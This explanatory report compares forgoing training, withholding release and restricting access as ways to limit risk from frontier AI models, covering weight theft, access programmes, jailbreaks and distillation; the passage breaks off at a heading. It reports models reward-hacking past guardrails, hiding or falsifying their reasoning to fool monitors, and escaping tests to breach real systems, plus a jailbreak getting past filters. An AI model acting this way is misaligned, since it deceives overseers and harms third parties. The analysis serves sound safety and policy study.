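# Not training, not releasing or restricting access: what each option does to the risk from a frontier AI model

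## What are the three options, and at what point in a model's life does each act?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. Its developer decides whether to train it, whether to let anyone outside the company use it, and how much of it those outsiders can use. The developer can hold back at any of these points if the model looks dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that staff at the two companies disagreed about what to do with their strongest models. Some wanted to reserve such models for use inside the company, while others wanted to stop training new ones. A third idea was to offer limited products, which Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarised as access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical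 applications, with the full capabilities kept from the public.

Mills's report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. It does not say how many favoured each option, and some of those who described the dispute over training work outside both companies. The sources' claim that the unreleased models are far stronger than the released ones has some public support, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory more than 150 years old. Their other claim, that researchers cannot reliably control those models, is much harder for outsiders to check. Faisal (2026) noted the same day, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, that neither company had announced a policy of the kind under debate. An OpenAI spokesperson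 told Mills only that new safety requirements could slow releases.

Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither step is a decision never to release or never to train a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great and that he thinks safe development is possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answered the next day that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and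 use the time to seek an international deal. Both men were writing about halting AI development in general. One company's decision not to train one model is a far smaller act, and how much it achieves depends on what competitors then do.

### One model, from first training run to open weights

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. This stage takes more money and time than any other, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The run starts with a computer, a dataset and some code, and produces weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Developers save copies during the run, so a thief could steal a partly trained model well before the run ends. At this stage, only staff with access to the training computers have legitimate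 access to the model.

A freshly pretrained model is rough, but it can have abilities that nobody has used yet. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist distinguishes creating a model, whose capabilities are hard to predict, from the later work of drawing those capabilities out. GPT-4, for example, proved good at working through problems in written steps. OpenAI then developed that ability, which led to the current generation of reasoning models. Someone who stole a model right after pretraining might therefore get abilities that its developer had not yet seen.

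In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards it for success, often while it uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model therefore acts on computers before anyone has finished checking what it can do, although outsiders still have no access to it. The main worry about this stage, as Mills describes it, is that more capable models get better at earning the reward in ways the developer did not intend, which can include bypassing safety guardrails when cheating raises the score. OpenAI concedes that progress in methods can blur the line between phases of training, so this stage is less distinct from pretraining than the names suggest.

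Testing overlaps with training. Staff, sometimes joined by a few outsiders, run the model to find out what it can do and whether it stays within its instructions. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who he proposes should have employee-like access. The model is finished or nearly finished by this point, and testers may give it tools and a difficult goal, so testing carries some danger. Scripps News refers to models that breached other companies during testing, and Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. Test results can also be misleading. Mills's unnamed sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it that satisfied the people monitoring them. If they are right, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

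Internal deployment begins when staff go beyond testing the model and use it for real work, such as writing the company's software or doing research on the next model. Many more employees can then reach it, as can any internal systems they connect it to. Anthropic has added a small barrier at this point. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Such research is only one of many internal uses. A developer could go further and store the weights without anyone running the model.

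Restricted access takes effect when outsiders start using the model. Either selected outsiders use the model or all outsiders use only part of its abilities, and the developer keeps the weights in both cases. Accounts of the November debate include both versions. Business Today describes products built around particular fields, while NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* describes release to a limited group of enterprise and research users. The difference matters for risk because a short customer list limits who can use the model, while a narrow product limits what anyone can get from it.

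With general access, anyone who signs up can use the model. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. The last stage, which many models never reach, is open weights, and the developer gives up all of these controls. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

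### Where each option cuts in

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions inside companies, such as whether to start a large training run or whether to release a model. Amodei's proposed legislation adds a decision between these two, whether to use the model internally. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risk before each new training run, before using the model internally and before selling it.

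Not training a model means skipping the training run that would create it. This option acts before pretraining, so the weights never exist. Postponing a run, as Anthropic did for at least six weeks, changes only the date, and every way the model could cause harm becomes possible again when the run starts.

Withholding release means training the model but giving nobody outside the company access to it, except evaluators who work under the developer's supervision, whose access counts as testing. A developer can choose this option at any time between the start of training and the first outside user. A major practical advantage is that the company can examine the model before it decides. Storing a model unused and giving it to every engineer both count as withholding release, but they carry quite different risks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it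 safe." The developer therefore needs to decide separately whether to deploy the model internally.

Restricted access acts last, at the edge of the company. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and probably used it.

There are six pathways from a model to harm. The table shows which of them each option closes for that model.

| Pathway | How harm arises | Forgoing training | Withholding release | Restricted access |
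|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The model takes harmful actions through its tools during training | Closed | Open | Open |
| Testing | The model escapes a test environment or attacks real systems from it | Closed | Open | Open |
| Internal use | The model causes harm while doing the company's work, or an employee misuses it | Closed | Open, unless the weights stay stored unused | Open |
| Theft | An intruder or insider copies the weights | Closed | Open | Open |
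| Approved users | A selected customer misuses the model or fails to control it | Closed | Closed | Open, to a limited group |
| General public | Anyone can turn the model to a harmful purpose | Closed | Closed | Closed if only selected users get in; partly open if everyone gets a reduced version |

Theft of the model's weights becomes possible during pretraining and stays possible for as long as a copy exists, whoever the authorised users are. Anthropic's precautions are some evidence that developers think this risk begins before release. Lotz reports that the company delayed pretraining mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. UA.News adds that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the weights harder to steal.

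One pathway can also open another. A thief who publishes stolen weights gives the public a model that its developer had withheld, with fewer safeguards than an ordinary release would have had. An approved user can pass on what the model produces. "Closed" in the table therefore means that the developer itself does not open the pathway, and some of the closed cells in the two right-hand columns depend on the weights not being stolen.

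Not training a model closes every pathway to harm from that model, but it doesn't remove the developer's existing models or stop its other experiments. UA.News reported that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay. Other developers may train something similar in the meantime. The number of open pathways is also a poor measure of danger, because one badly guarded pathway can pose more risk than five well-guarded ones.

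### Hazard, risk and what remains

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, risk and residual risk, which people tend to merge in ordinary speech. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk, in the definition Koessler and colleagues adopt, combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a precaution.

A model that can find and exploit security flaws in software is a hazard wherever its weights are stored. How much risk it poses depends on who can access it, what they or the model would do, and how bad the result would be. Not releasing the model leaves the hazard in place but makes some kinds of harm less likely. Not training it prevents the hazard from existing, so this option can be compared to elimination, the top level of the hierarchy of controls used in workplace safety. Some risk still remains if a competitor builds an equivalent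 model.

Koessler and colleagues also limit risk to harm to individuals and society, leaving out the company's own financial, legal and reputational risks. They consider benefits only later, when they ask how much risk is acceptable. On that approach, the revenue a company loses by withholding a model is a cost of the precaution, and the company should not subtract it from its estimate of the risk. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires systems it classes as high-risk to have an acceptable residual risk from each hazard and overall. The overall requirement matters for a frontier model because several pathways to harm that each look tolerable may not be tolerable together.

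One long-standing test of how much residual risk is acceptable is whether the risk is as low as is "reasonably practicable". British courts take the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Board cited the expense of shoring up its roadways in its defence. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse the measure only if it proves that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Unlike an even balance of the two, this test still requires a precaution when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. The test was not written for AI, but it carries over fairly easily. The sacrifice would be the delay, lost revenue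 and lost benefits of holding a model back, and a developer could decline to hold it back only by showing that these grossly outweighed the risk.

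## What does restricting access prevent, and what does it leave?

Restricted access ranges from a handful of vetted testers to a public service with a few topics blocked. Toby Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers should let people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer then has to limit what users can do and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described six levels of openness: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets customers connect their own software), downloadable, and fully open.

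Solaiman's gradient has a single scale, while the access programmes of 2026 differ both in who can use the model and in what each user gets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, also covers which outside systems the model may interact with. In practice there are roughly five degrees of access.

| Degree of access | Who gets in | What they get | Can the developer end it? |
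|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Nearly all of the model's abilities | Yes |
| Identity-checked programme | Applicants who pass checks | More than the public gets, depending on the tier | Yes |
| Outputs only | Customers of a product that runs the model in the background | One kind of result, such as a software patch | Yes |
| Filtered public service | Anyone who signs up | Everything except blocked requests | Yes |
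| Open weights | Anyone | Everything, once they have trained away the refusals | No |

Ending access stops future use. It doesn't take back what a user already has, such as a working attack on a piece of software.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer cannot recall open weights, because the copies run on other people's machines. The developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge before release, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a small amount of extra training may restore abilities that a model was meant to have "unlearned".

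In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2 for the second time in about a month. Silicon UK reported that the company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote. OpenAI published the weights that August and can't withdraw them, whatever people learn about the model. A developer can correct an error in a hosted model once somebody notices it, but a developer that plans to publish weights has to do all its testing first and consider the tools people will have for modifying the model years later.

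### Anthropic's Mythos models

The best-documented case of restricted access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic said the new general-purpose model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

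On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

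A week later the public got a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 blocks some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted organisations got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted. Anthropic had relied on a short customer list in April, but by June it was relying mainly on filters to keep hundreds of millions of people from using abilities the model still had.

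Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are one model, and the benchmark results suggest that the filters make it only slightly less useful to ordinary users. On a set of scientific computing tasks, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted version 75.3%. The weakness is that anyone who gets past Fable's filters has something close to Mythos for that request.

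Anthropic added the outputs-only degree of access in August. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it towards harm. In Claude Security, a scanning product, Mythos 5 reads the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask it for an attack. In October the company also opened a three-tier programme through which security teams can apply for the level of access that suits their work.

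### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It released a filtered version to the public and kept the strongest cyber capabilities for selected users, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Those users come in through a programme called Daybreak. The Blue tier removes the filters that OpenAI places around its general-purpose models, for approved defenders. The Red tier gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, which includes writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures for how often different versions completed requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining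 several flaws together:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue tier | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red tier | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red tier | 95.0% |

OpenAI ran this test itself, and completing a request is not the same as breaking into a system. Removing the outer filters changed almost nothing for these requests, because the model still refused them. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits to Red. Applicants go through identity checks and sign legal statements about what they will do, and OpenAI monitors their use.

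On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers and rated it Critical, up from High for the previous cyber model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that every approved Red customer would get the model within weeks. Under new precautions, customers can connect to the riskiest tools only from approved internet addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, and OpenAI continuously monitors for signs that the model is departing from its instructions.

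### The Commerce Department's order

A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off every customer because, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A law-firm note in the National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

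The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public account of its reasons comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If that is right, the order was out of proportion to the evidence, but outsiders can't check because the government has not published its own account.

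On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported no change for Fable 5. Mythos 5 could return first, despite being more dangerous, because so few people would have it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

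The episode supports the claim that hosted access is reversible, since a comparable order could not have recalled copies of open weights. But a developer can enforce a rule about users only if it can observe what the rule depends on. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationality from their accounts, so it shut down access for everyone to comply with a rule that applied only to some.

### How people get past the restrictions

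Even apart from theft and internal use, restricting access leaves a good deal of risk from approved users and the general public, the two groups whose use it is meant to control.

**Unauthorised users.** Bloomberg, citing documents and one person familiar with the matter, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos Preview without authorisation since the day Anthropic announced it (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The group guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group based its guess on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks.

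Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. It did not confirm everything Bloomberg reported, but if the report is accurate, outsiders had access for two weeks to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and they needed neither the weights nor a sophisticated hack. Giving 50 organisations access also gives it to their employees, and may give it to contractors and any software the organisations connect to the model.

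**Approved users and stolen accounts.** Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak customers to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. The key does not stop an approved customer from deliberately misusing their access. Monitoring might, but the companies' announcements of these programmes give no count of customers caught doing this, so it is hard to tell how common it is.

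An honest customer can also lose control of the model. On a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today. That reduces violations from about 55 in a thousand to fewer than one. The improvement may not carry over fully to real work, because a model can do better on situations that resemble its training. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the summer's escape from a test environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

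The most useful independent measure of a model's safeguards is how long skilled testers need to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. To defeat the safeguards against biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That roughly fortyfold increase would deter most casual users, but not a group willing to spend a working day on the problem.

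Fable 5 seems to have done better. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, after thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US government, the UK institute and others. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually. It aims to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop and to catch them through monitoring, which is why it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. Monitoring works best when an attacker needs many attempts or a long campaign, and helps much less when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

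**Distillation.** A rival can also train its own model on a restricted model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. These are Anthropic's own counts, for models that preceded Mythos. OpenAI said in November that attempts to misuse its models were increasing, including by groups that want to distil them, but CNA reported no number.

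The original developer's filters and monitoring don't apply to a distilled copy, and the developer can't recall it. The copy will usually be weaker than the original, and it is uncertain how much of the original's most dangerous ability transfers. Vetting customers hinders distillation by making it harder to open thousands of false accounts. Giving customers only finished outputs, such as a list of patches, makes distillation harder still, since these reveal less than a free conversation.

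### Is the defenders' head start worth the remaining risk?

The argument for giving a few defenders early access is that they can fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. There is good evidence that defenders find many flaws this way. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. Of the kernel flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

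Finding flaws protects nobody until someone fixes them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching what the models find. Accounts of OpenAI's results differ. The Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as reporting that all the flaws had been patched, while CNA said Mozilla had begun releasing fixes for Firefox and OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Linux work reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit. An attacker with the same access could presumably develop exploits at a similar cost, and would not have to wait for anyone to install a patch.

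The head start is also short. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, the period when restricted access helps defenders most would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would have avoided the reported leak, but defenders outside Anthropic would have lost part of that time to fix flaws with the model's help.

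Some security researchers think the restrictions are already too tight. TechCrunch reported their complaint that Blue's limits put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Blue's 2% completion rate partly supports this complaint, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how capable those open models are, and a defender who only needs to find and patch flaws may not need most of what Blue refuses. Restricting access also creates a fairness problem, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios pointed out. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools, compared with the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing in June.

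For cybersecurity, the evidence favours giving a small group early access over giving it to nobody, provided that the group can get patches out quickly. Each later customer tends to add less benefit. When the maker of an operating system or browser fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, while a typical company that joins later mostly protects itself. The risk that each customer adds, through a leak or a stolen account, doesn't fall in the same way. Later customers are therefore better suited to a product that gives them only the model's outputs than to direct access.

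The case for early access is weaker in biology, where Anthropic also gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.2. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines in days, but there is no way to protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. The main justification for giving life scientists early access therefore has to be the value of their research, and a developer should demand stronger evidence that its vetting and monitoring are effective before granting it.

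## Can the weights of a withheld model be stolen?

A developer that withholds a model still has the weights on its computers, and someone may steal them. Not training the model prevents this because there are no weights to steal. If the developer stores the finished model unused after training and testing, the risk of theft accounts for most of the remaining difference in risk between withholding the model and never training it.

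Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't cut off their access. As with open weights, the thief can train away the model's refusals, and a model built for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, has few to begin with.

Running a stolen model is also cheap compared with training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from them.

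### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, including hacking from outside, bribing staff and compromising a supplier. They defined a security level (SL) to match each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

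| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it requires, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products and access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Good industry practice throughout the company, with weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence |
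| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks; eight independent layers |

The main difference between SL4 and SL5 is how much a state wants the target. The leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but reserve the kind SL5 is meant to stop for a handful of priorities. A frontier model that its developer considers too dangerous to release could plausibly be one of those priorities.

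RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Even SL5 would not guarantee protection against theft, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

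The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. This disagreement is about the attackers who matter most for a withheld model. A company that lacks the SL2 measures is almost certainly insecure, but nobody can be nearly as confident that a company with all the SL4 measures is safe from a major state.

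SL5 still required years of preparation when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) appeared in May 2026. Its first revision, prepared with frontier AI companies and government partners, concentrates on measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A developer that discovers during testing that its new model is dangerous can withhold it the same day, but can't build a new data centre in time to protect the weights.

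### How well do developers protect their weights?

In March 2025, Anthropic's policy was to start introducing new security protections before releasing a model if tests showed that the model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. But the weights already exist during testing, so a thief could take them before the company had introduced the protections.

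By November 2026 Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, largely because it required better security first. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Its restricted computing clusters are for both training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. These changes should give an attacker fewer ways in, although software that Anthropic writes quickly with Claude's help could contain new flaws.

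Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei, quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, calls this representative of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. If he is right, other developers have had similar numbers of flaws, and some may not have fixed them yet. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws could have helped someone reach the weights.

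In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced precautions such as hardware keys and approved internet addresses for its cyber models. These protect customers' access to a hosted service, and are little evidence of how well the company guards the weights.

AI companies' security has sometimes been quite basic. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI after RAND's report, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become less common. Any company that stored weights this way failed a requirement of SL2, RAND's second-lowest security level.

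Outsiders can't easily check whether this has improved. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic alone knows when it originally planned to start training and decides when its security is good enough. The article accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the filing is no evidence that the new defences work. Another RAND report, which draws on the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, lists verification of compliance as one of four things a government needs to enforce security standards. Until someone independent verifies it, a developer's stated security level is only its own assessment.

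### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited reports of a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model leak that the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both leaks became known because copies circulated openly.

A government that steals weights for its own use would probably keep them secret. RAND says most advanced hacking groups remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI", a remark Anthropic later quoted in its position on open-weight models. He could have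 meant weights, know-how or something else, so the remark doesn't establish that any state has stolen a frontier model.

Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so a developer learns of a theft only if it detects the intrusion or the copy turns up somewhere. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. Anthropic has proposed that developers be legally required to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. This requirement would cover only the thefts that developers detect.

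### Does it matter how the developer uses the model?

The risk of theft depends partly on what the developer does with the weights. A public service must stay online at all hours, and RAND notes that this limits how far a developer can isolate the model. Customers never handle the weights. They send requests through an interface that the developer can design to make copying difficult, so the greater danger is an intruder who reaches the computers behind the interface.

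Using a model only inside the company removes the public interface and may require fewer copies of the weights. But some internal work, such as retraining the model, needs more direct access to the weights than answering a customer's question does. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights, and some insisted on no more than the low tens. If a company withholds a model but gives hundreds of researchers direct access to its weights, it may have done little to prevent theft.

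Offline storage offers the best protection. For weights that aren't in production use, RAND's SL5 benchmark requires a completely isolated network and rules that stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. A corrupt employee, a physical break-in or a forgotten copy on another system could still defeat these precautions. The developer also has to train and test the model before it can put the weights into storage, and a thief may take them during that time.

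Securing the weights doesn't protect the knowledge used to train the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that someone can reveal part of it in a brief conversation. A rival with enough computing power could use it to train a similar model. If a company forgoes a training run, its researchers don't learn anything more from that run, but they keep the knowledge they already have.

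### How the risk grows over time

A small yearly chance of theft adds up to a large chance overall if the developer keeps the weights for long enough. If the chance is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 5% yearly chance, for example, becomes about a 14% chance over three years.

| Yearly chance of theft | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
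|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |

These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are very hard to estimate because states keep their attacks secret. But how the weights are stored can matter a lot. If moving them offline reduced the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%, five years offline would carry about as much risk as one year online.

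If the chance of theft is 5% a year, Anthropic's six-week delay in creating the weights avoids only about 0.6 percentage points of risk by itself. If the company used those six weeks to reduce the yearly chance to 3%, the risk over three years would fall from 14% to 9%. The delay would therefore do little to reduce the risk unless security improved.

The yearly chance of theft will change as attackers get better tools, including AI models that find software flaws, and developers use similar tools to fix those flaws first. The years aren't fully independent either, because an intruder who gets into the company's systems one year may not reach the weights until the next.

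Deleting every copy stops the risk from growing, but it can't undo a theft that has already happened. If the risk of theft is 5% a year, a developer that keeps a finished model for three months of testing and then deletes it runs a risk of a little over 1%, plus any risk during training. This is much closer to the risk from not training the model than indefinite storage would be. A developer that no longer needs a withheld model, for safety research or another strong reason, should usually delete it.

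### Do stolen models become obsolete too quickly to matter?

One objection is that a stolen frontier model will soon be out of date. Daily Sabah reported that Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, and open models tend to follow within months. RAND agrees that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

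This is a good reason to spend less on guarding a model once open models have matched it, but a much weaker one when a developer has just withheld the model, because a thief could use it before anyone else has an equivalent. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos in its first month, for example, could have spent most of the defenders' head start exploiting flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

How quickly a stolen model becomes less dangerous also depends on the kind of harm it could cause. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to an attacker as people fix the flaws it can find. A model that can help someone create a pathogen may be just as dangerous five years later, even if newer models are far more capable. That theft would stop mattering much only if models with the same dangerous ability became freely available, which would itself be a serious problem.

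Withholding a model may make its weights more attractive to thieves, because a rival can't distil a model it can't query. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that the case for protecting weights becomes stronger as distillation becomes harder for Chinese companies. A developer that withholds a model because of its dangerous abilities should therefore guard it more closely than the models it sells.

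## What harm can an unreleased model do inside the company?

A withheld model can do harm even if nobody steals it, because staff still test it and may later deploy it internally. A developer can test a model without deploying it. For example, it might test a finished model for a month, decide the model is too dangerous, and never let its engineers use it.

### The breaches during testing

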